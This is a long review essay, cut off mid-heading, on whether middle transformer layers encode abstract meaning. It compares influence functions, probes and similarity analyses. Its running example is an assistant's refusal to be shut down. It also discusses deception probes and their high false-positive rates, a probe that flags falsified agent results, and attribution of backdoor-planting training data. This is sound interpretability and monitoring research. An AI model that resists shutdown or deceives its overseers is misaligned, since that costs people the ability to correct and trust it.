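Grosse and colleagues also tested abstraction in a way that did not depend on anyone's reading of the passages. They translated the shutdown query and the water query into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the top ten English passages still influenced the translated queries. The translated queries share hardly any words with the English passages, so surface overlap cannot explain much of the remaining influence. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their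 influence grew with model size. This is good evidence that larger models generalise more abstractly. If the middle layers are responsible, most of the remaining influence should be there, but Grosse and colleagues report the result only for the network as a whole.

### Which layers identify the examples that matter?

Other researchers have compared layers to find out which ones they can leave out, because scoring every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute. They judge a layer by deleting the training examples with the highest or lowest scores at that layer, retraining the model, and seeing what changes. This is stronger evidence than reading passages, but it tests which layers give useful scores, not whether the model abstracts or copies.

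Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 for measuring influence at the word embeddings, the bottom layer of the network, to reduce what they call the cancellation effect. If nearly every training example pulls on a weight, but in opposing directions, the weight hardly moves during training. Each example can still get a large influence score through that weight, so the scores are a poor guide to which examples matter. They measured the effect by dividing the total size of the pulls by the distance the weights moved.

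In a small convolutional network that sorted news stories into four topics, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. The researchers then removed the examples that most supported a prediction and measured the change in the model's score for the correct topic. The average change was −0.077 when they chose the examples by first-layer influence, −0.075 with the second layer, −0.016 with the last layer, and −0.065 with all layers together. Because the first two layers gave almost the same result, this test is better evidence for using early layers in general than for using the embeddings in particular.

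Yeh and colleagues also tested BERT, a transformer that researchers often fine-tune for classification. On a dataset of toxic comments, removing examples chosen by their embedding-layer scores changed the prediction by −0.100 on average, compared with −0.013 for the last layer. On news topics, the figures were −0.166 and −0.021. These tests did not include BERT's middle layers, so they show only that the embedding layer works better than the last layer. Yeh and colleagues also limit their finding about the last layer to models trained to produce a single classification score, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

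Their work is more useful here for showing what kind of information low-layer influence contains. They compared the gradients for the embedding of the word "not" across several sentences. The similarity was 0.34 between two examples that both used "not" to express dislike, and −0.05 when one of the two used it in "not only". The gradient therefore reflected how the sentence used the word.

Influence could pass even between sentences that shared no ordinary words, because every input began and ended with the same special tokens. For those tokens, an example about finding someone annoying had a similarity of 1.15 with one about finding reading boring, but −0.05 with an unrelated one about learning the piano.

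A deletion test supports the same conclusion. On a dataset where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, deleting examples chosen by a standard measure of word overlap had almost no effect (−0.004), while deleting those chosen by embedding-layer influence had a large one (−0.198). Word overlap is a poor guide on this task because a single "not" can reverse the right answer. Influence at the embedding layer, the lowest layer, can pass only through shared tokens, yet it still reflected more than the examples' words. Influence in the lower layers therefore does not show that the model is copying.

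Vitel and Chhabra disputed the preference for embeddings in 2025. They took eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and corrupted some of the training data. They fine-tuned four models, scored the training examples with different groups of layers, removed the 30 per cent with the lowest scores and trained again. A good group of layers should give the corrupted examples the lowest scores, so that removing them improves the retrained model. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

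Their headline conclusion is that middle attention layers are better estimators of influence than the embeddings. The results by model are more mixed:

| Model | Number of layers | Best groups of layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 18–23 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 4–7, but no better than removing examples at random |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0–6 and 7–13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 8–15, closely followed by 0–7 |

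In RoBERTa, the best group was the last quarter of the layers. In the other three models, it was usually the second quarter. Grosse and colleagues divide a network into thirds, so the second quarter falls partly in their lower third and partly in their middle third. "Middle" therefore refers to slightly different layers in the two papers.

The method of combining scores also changed the rankings. Vitel and Chhabra applied one of their influence measures to Mistral's classification head, the final layer that outputs the label. The measure ranked twelfth there when they averaged scores, but tied for first when they counted votes. Rankings of layers that can change this much with the method of combining scores are not a very stable guide to what the layers have learned.

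Spotting a wrong label is also a different task from finding a related theme. If two almost identical film reviews carry opposite labels, a layer could expose the error by matching the reviews as near-copies, without any abstraction. So even where middle layers did best, the result lends little support to the 2023 claim.

One study compared how different layers scored the same examples and found that the layers fell into early, middle and late groups. Scores agreed within each group but were only weakly correlated between groups. This result, which comes from open models, supports the idea that rankings restricted to different depths pick out different training examples. It doesn't show whether the examples ranked highly by the middle layers are any more abstract.

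### Do influence scores track meaning in large models?

These findings assume that influence scores are worth dividing among layers. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that the methods it tests consistently perform poorly in most settings. According to Vitel and Chhabra, the tasks included finding harmful training data and identifying examples that had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. One cause is the approximation of curvature, and another is that fine-tuning may not have settled at a stable set of weights. The most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in a model's weights, which may not change its behaviour.

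Vitel and Chhabra reply that those tests averaged the scores over all layers, and that choosing and combining layers differently can give better results. Their Mistral results support this, but their Llama results are closer to the sceptics' findings, since no choice of layers clearly beat random removal under ordinary averaging. Neither study used EK-FAC, the approximation used for the 2023 results, so the failures may not apply to it.

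Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give more encouraging evidence for EK-FAC in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five small transformers, each with eight layers and about 67 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, and studied 15 points of grammar. One was the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each point, they set aside sentences that showed the construction directly, identified the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the data, and retrained the models from scratch without those 60,000.

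Removing the sentences identified by influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for all 15 points of grammar in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, and on the others by 0.3. So influence scores can identify groups of training texts that a model depended on, even though they predict the effect of any single text poorly.

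Those sentences scored only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as the random ones on a standard measure of word overlap with the test sentences, but they met structural conditions of the construction at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. This is generalisation from structure, and the models were less than a tenth of the size of the one whose influential passages had seemed to Grosse and colleagues to match on little more than shared words.

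The choice of query may explain some of the contrast. Dai and colleagues asked what made the model prefer a correct sentence to an almost identical incorrect one, averaging over hundreds of such pairs, rather than what made a particular sentence likely. The sentences in each pair share most of their wording, so the effect of that wording should largely cancel out. If so, whether influence appears to follow words or structure depends partly on the query. The same could be true of a comparison between layers, though Dai and colleagues did not divide their scores by layer.

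Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, took questions from five benchmarks, set each in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or JSON (a structured data format), and compared their gradients. Questions from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had a similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark with different kinds of answer had a similarity of about zero. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

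The researchers left out the embedding and output tables, so shared answer words could not produce the effect through those weights. The gradients shared the form of the answer, which a contrast between shared words and shared themes leaves out. A passage could influence the assistant's refusal to be shut down partly because it is a dialogue in which someone declines a request, though a human reader who sees a robot in the passage would naturally attribute the influence to the robot.

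This result applies only partly to the 2023 study, because Kim and colleagues used fine-tuning examples and plain gradients, without the curvature correction that made such a difference in the earlier work. They also note that previous evidence of abstract influence concerns pretraining documents. Their experiment used whole-network gradients, so it cannot show whether form matters more at some depths than at others.

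*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods from four families. The families use gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate embedding model, or counts of shared words. An embedding model represents texts as vectors so that similar texts lie close together. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five tasks and had each method score 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task.

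Agreement between families was low, and the pattern was stable across models. The correlation between gradient-based scores and embedding similarity was negligible. Embedding similarity roughly tracks whether a human reader would say two texts are about the same thing. So over a random set of documents, a text's similarity in subject to the query is almost useless for predicting its influence score. This is a reason not to treat influence and similarity in subject as interchangeable, but it does not contradict the 2023 examples. Those come from the extreme top of a list of millions, where the link between the two could be much stronger.

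Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that different methods grouped together. Gradient-based and embedding-based methods often grouped examples with a similar structure or kind of response, even when they shared few keywords. Some groups contained both safety refusals and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which differ in subject but both involve an assistant explaining what it can't do. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare layers, and they note that the agreement between methods may change when attribution covers a different subset of the weights.

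### No direct replication

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 2023 layer pattern on an open model. The original study would be hard to repeat exactly because it used Anthropic's own research models, which the company has not released.

The closest attempt is in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which applies both EK-FAC and its own method to one of the 2023 queries on Pythia-2.8B, an open model. Both methods did poorly, though the search covered only 400 training texts and the model was small by the standards of the 2023 study, where clear thematic matches appeared mainly in larger models. EK-FAC also sometimes gave different results when rerun with the same settings. This is a concern for any claim about layers, because the share of influence in one third of a network is unlikely to be more reliable than the total.

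*Usable XAI* (2024) fine-tuned larger open models, up to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, on 5,183 scientific abstracts and used EK-FAC to trace generated text back to them. This shows the computation is feasible outside Anthropic, but the study added the layers' contributions into one score for each abstract. In early 2026, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* still described the influence of training data on a model's intermediate components as "largely unexplored".

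## What can probes show about meaning in the middle layers?

Probing takes far less compute than calculating influence, so researchers have published many more probing studies. If meaning were easiest to read in the middle layers, and wording near the input and output, that would fit the pattern Grosse and colleagues found in 2023. The support would be indirect because probes read activations, while layerwise influence concerns changes to the weights.

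### From a classifier to a claim about depth

Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layers a model registers that a user is about to switch it off. She collects a few thousand messages, labels each one, runs them all through the model without changing its weights, and saves the activations at every layer. Each message yields one vector per token, so she either averages the vectors or keeps only the last. Then, for each layer $\ell$, she trains a probe such as

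$$p(y\mid h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector from layer $\ell$, $y$ is the label, and $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the probe's weights, the only numbers that training changes. The softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. She then tests each probe on messages it wasn't trained on and plots accuracy against layer. Most claims about depth are based on this kind of curve.

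Researchers usually keep probes linear, like this one, because a weighted sum can do little computing of its own. A more powerful probe might work out the answer by combining information in the activations that the model itself never combined.

A whole curve is awkward to report, so papers often reduce it to one or two numbers. Peak depth is the layer with the highest accuracy. The accuracy-weighted mean layer, which Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call the centre of mass, is

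$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

where $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$. Dividing either number by the index of the last layer puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

A probe might score 0.70 at every layer of a nine-layer model (numbered 0 to 8) except layer 2, where it scores 0.71. The peak depth is then 2/8 = 0.25, in the lower third. The weighted mean is 25.22/6.31, or about 4.0, which is about 0.50 on the common scale, in the middle. Neither number means much, because the property is about equally readable at every layer, and with 500 test messages the peak amounts to five extra correct answers.

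The weighted mean also moves very little when there is a real trend. If accuracy climbs steadily from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.90 at layer 8, the mean is only 0.56. If guessing would score 0.50, subtracting that from every accuracy before taking the mean gives a more sensible 0.71. The subtraction doesn't help with a flat curve, which gives 0.50 with or without it.

Nearly flat curves do occur. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) used probes to identify which of four constructions a sentence contained. A construction is a pattern of verb and objects, like the one in "she gave him a book". Accuracy was near the chance level of 25 per cent at layer 1 and above 90 per cent from layer 2 to layer 12, a jump the paper calls a "Sharp Rise in Middle Layers". If we assume 92 per cent for all the later layers, the mean depth weighted by accuracy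 is 0.53 (where layer 1 is 0 and layer 12 is 1), even though probes could already identify the construction at layer 2.

The idea that a model's layers progress from words to meaning draws heavily on work from 2019, when several groups probed BERT. One group placed surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantic features towards the top. Because this puts meaning above the middle layers, even the classic probing results don't fully match the 2023 influence results.

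### Word relations and the wording of the test

Diera and Scherp asked whether a probe could tell how two words are related. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a lexical database, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into three sentence templates such as "The word A relates to B". No word in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs. They probed three models with 6, 12 and 32 layers. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, gave these accuracies:

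| Relation | Example | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | happy, sad | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| No relation | dog, table | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| More specific | dog, beagle | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Same meaning | happy, joyful | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| More general | dog, animal | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The best layer beats the average by between 0.02 and 0.09, so these curves are fairly flat. The weighted mean layer was close to 0.5 for every relation in all three models. Diera and Scherp say that the peaks are broad and uncertain, but they still conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers. I don't think a weighted mean of 0.5 can support that, since a signal spread evenly across the layers would also produce it.

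A second test applied the Llama probes to a sentence template that had not appeared in training. Accuracy averaged over the layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.84 to 0.92. With bare word pairs, the mean was 0.55 and the best layer reached 0.74. A mean of 0.47 with a peak of 0.92 shows that accuracy differed greatly between layers, so much of the flatness in the original results seems to depend on testing the probes with familiar sentences. The paper attributes the loss to the calibration of the probes and suggests that the information is still there. That may well be right, but the layers whose probes remain accurate when the wording changes are a better starting point for working out where a relation is encoded.

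### Is it the rule or the words?

A probe for meaning is easier to interpret when compared with a probe for the words themselves. If both are accurate at a layer, the layer may only encode the words, and the meaning may be decoded from them. A layer is a much better candidate for abstraction if its meaning is easy to decode but the words are hard to recover.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, built such a test from patterns of repetition. For example, the rule ABBA can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They used six four-word rules and two vocabularies with no words in common. Each sequence contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a probe to identify the rule in sequences from one vocabulary, tested it on the other, then swapped the vocabularies and averaged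 the results. They trained a second probe to identify the last visible word.

For the rule probe, 50 per cent accuracy is a more useful baseline than the 17 per cent or so expected from guessing, because every three-word opening fits exactly two of the six rules. ABB, for example, could continue as ABBA or ABBB. If a layer encoded only the pattern of the unfinished example, the probe could still get half the answers right. To do better, the probe would also need information from the two complete examples.

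In Qwen3-8B, the rule was easiest to read in the middle layers, where the identity of the last word became harder to read. The rule probe also worked on a new vocabulary that shared no words with the original, so recognising particular words can't explain its success. This is the cleanest probing evidence here that middle layers do something abstract. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed the same broad pattern, though it appeared at a shallower depth in the smallest Qwen model and was less distinct in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues count all of these results as support because their hypothesis requires only that an abstract stage exist somewhere inside the network. That is reasonable for models of different sizes, but it also means the hypothesis is compatible with many possible results.

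To isolate each layer's contribution, the probes were given only what that layer adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream. When the word probe does badly on a middle layer, the layer isn't adding much information about the word's identity. Lower layers may have already added that information, in which case it is still in the residual stream for later layers to use. So the result shows where the model adds information about the rule, but not that it has discarded the words.

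Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, probed the whole running vector on ordinary sentences. They used one set of probes to test whether each input token could be recovered from the activations at its position. To measure meaning, they turned each layer's activations into sentence vectors and tested these on a standard set of tasks, such as classification and retrieval. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to represent sentence meaning.

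Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle. It then recovered somewhat before getting worse again near the output. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, but the results for meaning do not, because meaning was not easier to read in the middle, where token identity was hardest to read. On classification, retrieval and several other kinds of task, performance improved from the lower to the middle layers, dipped at roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the way through, and recovered near the top. Clustering and reranking had no such dip. The best scores usually came from the last few layers.

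They also ran a test that compares three sentences and needs no probe. In one example, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second rephrases it, and the third copies the first but changes "inside" to "outside". A layer passes if its vectors for the first two are closer together than either is to the third. Failures caused by shared words were most common in the same middle region where the probes had the most trouble recovering the words. These results are compatible. A linear probe has to pick out the exact token, but two vectors can stay close because their sentences share most of their words, even when no probe can identify those words. A failed token probe therefore doesn't show that the wording no longer affects the vectors.

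Rizwan and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Pass rates were nearly the same up to about mid-depth, and the tuned versions had higher rates after that. If this holds more widely, some of the effects of instruction tuning are easier to see in the upper half of the network. The 2023 influence scores could not have reflected those effects, because they came from pretrained models.

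The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. A pattern like ABBA is abstract in that any words can fill it, but it has nothing to do with what the words mean. Middle layers could represent such patterns well even if the meaning of a whole sentence emerges only in later layers. The 2023 claim was about theme, which is closer to what Rizwan and colleagues measured, and their results are less favourable to it than the other study's.

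Properties that aren't abstract can also become readable in the middle layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remained in its answer to a maths problem. Errors were large in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third and levelled off in the upper third. Remaining length depends partly on content, since a harder problem needs a longer answer, but it isn't an abstract property like a theme.

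### How far the controls go

A probe may learn a task from its own training data rather than detect information already in the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. Researchers give every word a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and compare the scores. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise.

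*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) used a related control. The researchers trained models on nouns that each went with one of ten shapes, then probed for the correct shape. Accuracy rose from 83–87 per cent at layer 1 to 99.2 per cent at layer 6, compared with 11.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so the associations were clearly in the model. But when the researchers gave the models new nouns, to see whether they had learned the general pattern behind the pairs, performance stayed at chance. The models had only memorised the pairs, which shows that probe accuracy can rise with depth and far exceed its control without the model having learned anything broader.

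Another precaution is to keep the test words out of the probe's training. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a probe on BERT was trained to classify whether one word names a broader category than another, as "animal" does for "dog". Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the category word was new to the probe, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new. Most of the apparent knowledge of categories had come from familiar words. In their own work on six relations, Cao and colleagues found that the words themselves tended to matter more than their context in the causal (next-token prediction) model they tested, while context mattered more in the other kinds of model.

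Diera and Scherp's probes did better than chance on new words, so this control doesn't always remove the effect. It can still leave a shortcut, because new words may share general traits with old ones. For example, "vehicle" and "animal" are both words for broad categories, and a probe could learn to detect such a word without learning how it relates to its partner. To test for direction, Diera and Scherp swapped the two words, which should turn "more general" into "more specific" and the reverse. In Llama, accuracy at the best layer fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs that were originally "more general" and from 0.89 to 0.65 for pairs that were originally "more specific". It stayed at 0.91 for unrelated pairs. The probes had learned something about direction, but a good part of their accuracy on the "more specific" pairs depended on word order.

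A probe that is highly accurate in the lowest layers sometimes relies on something superficial, such as sentence length or a few telling words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probe scores back to features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal for a toxicity probe. A feature that contributed to a sentiment probe responded to words of praise, even inside proper names. For a truthfulness probe, the useful features were in the middle layers, and most of the informative ones detected falsehood. The layer where a probe succeeds can therefore depend on whether the property has obvious keywords, which can be detected early.

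Researchers can measure some of these shortcuts directly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical sentences did better when the datasets being compared had similar sentence lengths and more words in common, but concluded that this similarity explains only part of the accuracy. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses separate probes for higher-order properties and for surface properties, such as sentence length and whether a given word appears. Researchers can also build controls into the data. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026), a study of how models represent jealousy, uses pairs of scenarios that differ only in the factor of interest, and adds the day of the week as a placebo that should make no difference. Such controls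 work well only against shortcuts that researchers have anticipated.

None of these studies rules out the objection that a model may never use the property a probe detects, which would take an intervention. Testing a probe from one layer on other layers can settle a narrower point, whether later layers do anything new with the information or just pass it along. Suppose the shutdown probe from layer 12 works equally well, unchanged, on layers 13 to 50. Then the information is probably in the residual stream in the same form, and a high score at layer 50 gives no reason to associate shutdown with that layer. If the probe fails on later layers, the result is harder to interpret, because those layers may have turned the information into something more abstract, or may only have rescaled it or added other information. Diera and Scherp, like Rizwan and colleagues, trained a new probe at every layer,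 which will succeed whether or not the information has changed form. Zhang and colleagues probed what each layer adds, which tests the point more directly because information that a layer only passes along doesn't appear in its contribution.

### Deception probes on honest text

Most of these properties are easy to label. Deception is harder to label because the same sentence can be a lie or a line in a play. Deception probes are therefore a good test of whether anyone can read intent from a layer, and so distinguish a model that has an aim from one that is imitating someone who has one.

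Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained in 2025 on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill's group trained one on statements of fact that the model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave both probes text that resembles deception but in which the model misleads nobody, so every alarm is a false positive.

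In some of these tests the model said false things openly, as sarcasm or in a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In others it answered as an alien or a medieval peasant with limited knowledge. The remaining tests used lies from the role-play data and gave the model an innocent reason to repeat them, such as being an actor playing a student who has to recite "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", or translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie.

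False-positive rates were between 87 and 100 per cent for sarcasm, the wrong-answers game, counterfactual statements and recital. They were below 36 per cent for the alien, paraphrase and translation. For the medieval peasant, the rate was 96 per cent with the role-play probe and 4 per cent with the other probe.

The recital result matters most here. An actor who recites a liar's line is imitating a liar, and both probes flagged nearly all such lines. If someone trained a probe the same way on assistants that refuse to be shut down, a high score wouldn't show whether the assistant had an aim of its own or was repeating a robot's line from a story. Choosing a middle layer wouldn't obviously help, because deceptive intent occurs in the training examples together with falsehood, role-play and a certain kind of situation, and a probe can use any of these to separate the two classes.

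What the probes respond to is less clear. Gupta and colleagues suggest role-play, factual errors or deception as a topic. Falsehood alone doesn't explain the results, since paraphrased lies usually passed even though they are still false. The rate for the alien may be low because, in the example the paper prints, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The gap between 96 and 4 per cent for the peasant suggests that two probes with the same name, on the same model, can detect quite different things.

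Gupta and colleagues stress that these rates are specific to two probes. One of the probes was also used outside its usual conditions, since it was trained on unfinished statements and the researchers averaged its scores over whole responses. A stricter threshold for flagging a lie would lower the false-positive rates but miss more real lies.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that such probes detect intent and not particular content. Each of its training pairs contains the same statement, for example about the blue whale, after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers tried three layers of Gemma 2 9B and concentrated on layer 20 of 42, near the middle. Because the statements are identical, a probe can't use their content as a shortcut in training. But the instructions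 assign different roles, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role, and it would then also flag role-play with no intent to deceive.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe's high score may have little to do with intent. The researchers ran records of Google's Gemini working as an agent through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's layer 27. The probe for falsified results ranked a deceptive record above an innocent one about 98 per cent of the time. It had no access to Gemini's activations, so it was detecting GLM's representation of what Gemini had written, not Gemini's internal state. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive records, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent.

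Probes that target something narrower than intent have been more successful. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) detect statements the model believes to be false, and can distinguish a lie from an identical honest denial. However, they combine six layers spread across most of the network, so they don't favour any one depth.

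## What does comparing patterns of similarity across layers add?

Similarity methods start without labels, whereas a probe can only find a property that somebody thought to label. They record which inputs have similar activations at a layer, then compare that pattern with the pattern at another layer, in another model or in a table of human judgements. If activations were similar for sentences with the same words in the lower layers, and for sentences with the same meaning in the middle layers, that would fit what Grosse and colleagues found with influence scores.

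### Four sentences at two layers

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with models. Four sentences are enough to show how it works:

- A: The pilot light went out.
- B: The pilot went out.
- C: Engineers disabled our robot.
- D: Technicians switched an android off.

A and B share four words, but one is about a flame and the other about a person. C and D mean nearly the same thing but share no words.

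A researcher runs the sentences through a model and saves one vector per sentence at each layer. For each layer, she computes the similarity of every pair of vectors. Four sentences make six pairs, so each layer has six similarities. She compares these with each pair's word overlap (the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across both) and with human ratings of how close their meanings are. The ratings and layer similarities below are invented.

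| Pair | Word overlap | Meaning | Lower layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The last step is to correlate the columns. The lower layer correlates at 0.97 with word overlap and −0.06 with meaning. The middle layer correlates at 0.04 with word overlap and 0.93 with meaning. The two layers correlate at only 0.24 with each other, so the model has regrouped the sentences between the lower layer and the middle one.

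The result here depends almost entirely on two of the six pairs, which is why real studies use hundreds or thousands of inputs. Researchers also have to choose those inputs carefully, because ordinary passages about the same subject tend to share words. The word table and the meaning table would then look much alike, and a layer could match both.

RSA compares patterns of similarity rather than individual vector entries, so it can compare layers of different widths, or a language model with a brain scan.

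### What CKA ignores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does a similar job. The main difference, according to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), is that RSA compares inputs by the distance between their vectors and CKA by their dot product. Let $K$ be the table of dot products between $m$ inputs at one layer, and $L$ the same table at another. The formula, which *MIPIC* (2026) sets out in full, comes down to

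$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}},\qquad H=I-\tfrac1m\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts averages, which removes anything all the inputs have in common. The numerator then multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

Rotating all of a layer's vectors, scaling them by a common factor or shifting them by a constant doesn't change CKA. Two layers can therefore score 1 even though they encode "robot" along different directions, and a probe trained on one would fail on the other. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" only for the stronger property, where the directions match too and a readout learned in one language works in another.

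Many recent studies use a third kind of measure, based on neighbours. They find each input's nearest neighbour in one set of activations and check how close the same two inputs are in the other set. This measure ignores the overall layout of the activations.

### Renamed variables, paraphrases and translations

Code makes a clean test because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, replaced variable names with random strings and kept only the functions that still passed their tests. They compared each model's activations on a function before and after the renaming, and on solutions to the same problem in different programming languages. Both kinds of similarity were highest, or nearly so, in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

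A separate probe for grammatical structure did worst at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, both within the bands where renaming mattered least. The bands barely overlap in relative depth, though. Llama's band lies in the second quarter of its 32 layers, while Qwen's starts near the midpoint of its 64.

Yin and colleagues call their method RSA, but they average the cosine similarity of matched functions only, whereas RSA would also use the unmatched pairs. The unmatched pairs matter because the vectors at a layer can all point in roughly the same direction, and then two unrelated functions would also score highly. Early layers also had fairly high similarity, so the case for the middle band depends a good deal on the syntax probe.

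Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did check unrelated sentences. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, about 2,000 short sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules". Each had a paraphrase ("The rules must be followed with care") and a partner with the same grammar but a different meaning ("We can barely see the stars"). They measured similarity with a neighbour-based score, which would be 1 if every nearest neighbour matched. Unrelated sentences scored 0 at every layer.

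Sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the tokens in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and translations behaved similarly. This is good evidence that meaning becomes more prominent towards the middle. But similarity between paraphrases fell clearly only at the last layer, which fits poorly with the idea that the upper third of the layers is devoted to wording. Gemma3-12b also departed from the pattern, with an earlier rise followed by a dip.

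To isolate meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into six languages, then removed the direction of that average from the sentence's own vector. Similarity between paraphrases dropped, mostly in the central layers, while similarity between sentences with the same grammar hardly changed. But removing an average for grammar also reduced similarity between paraphrases, so meaning and grammar aren't fully separable.

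*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also found that English sentences shared the most neighbours with their Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean translations in the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. Comparing an image with its caption is an even stricter test, since an image has no words. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) found that after models were trained on images, images and their captions had the most similar neighbourhoods in intermediate layers, for example layers 8 to 13 of InternVL2-8B.

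They also gave models multiple-choice questions about images and shuffled which letter went with which answer. About 40 to 50% of the way through the network, the nearest neighbours of an input mostly showed the same kind of object. In later layers, inputs were grouped instead by the letter the model was about to produce. That fits the idea that the later layers turn a conclusion into particular tokens.

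Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation for the peak in the middle layers. They built artificial languages from a tree of rules, in which the upper, more abstract rules were shared between languages and the lower ones differed. An ideal next-token predictor works up the tree from the words it has seen to infer the abstract variables, then works back down to a word. If a model's layers carry out these steps in order, the shared variables appear in the middle layers. Small transformers trained on these languages showed roughly this profile. Doshi and colleagues assume that languages share an abstract level, so their theory can't prove that they do, but it shows that ordinary next-token prediction could produce abstract representations in the middle layers without the model having any goal of its own.

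Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, seem at first to contradict this. They took 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions and measured the distance from each sentence's vector to the average vector of each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the average of their own language.

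Both findings can be true. Suppose every French sentence had the same activations as its Spanish version plus one constant vector. The languages would form separate clusters, but the sentences within each cluster would be arranged in the same way. The translation results show that middle layers arrange sentences by meaning, and Martins and Dunn show that these layers still encode the language. A layer can gain abstract information without losing surface information, and the similarity studies are mainly evidence of the gain.

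### A peak in dimension, and the brain

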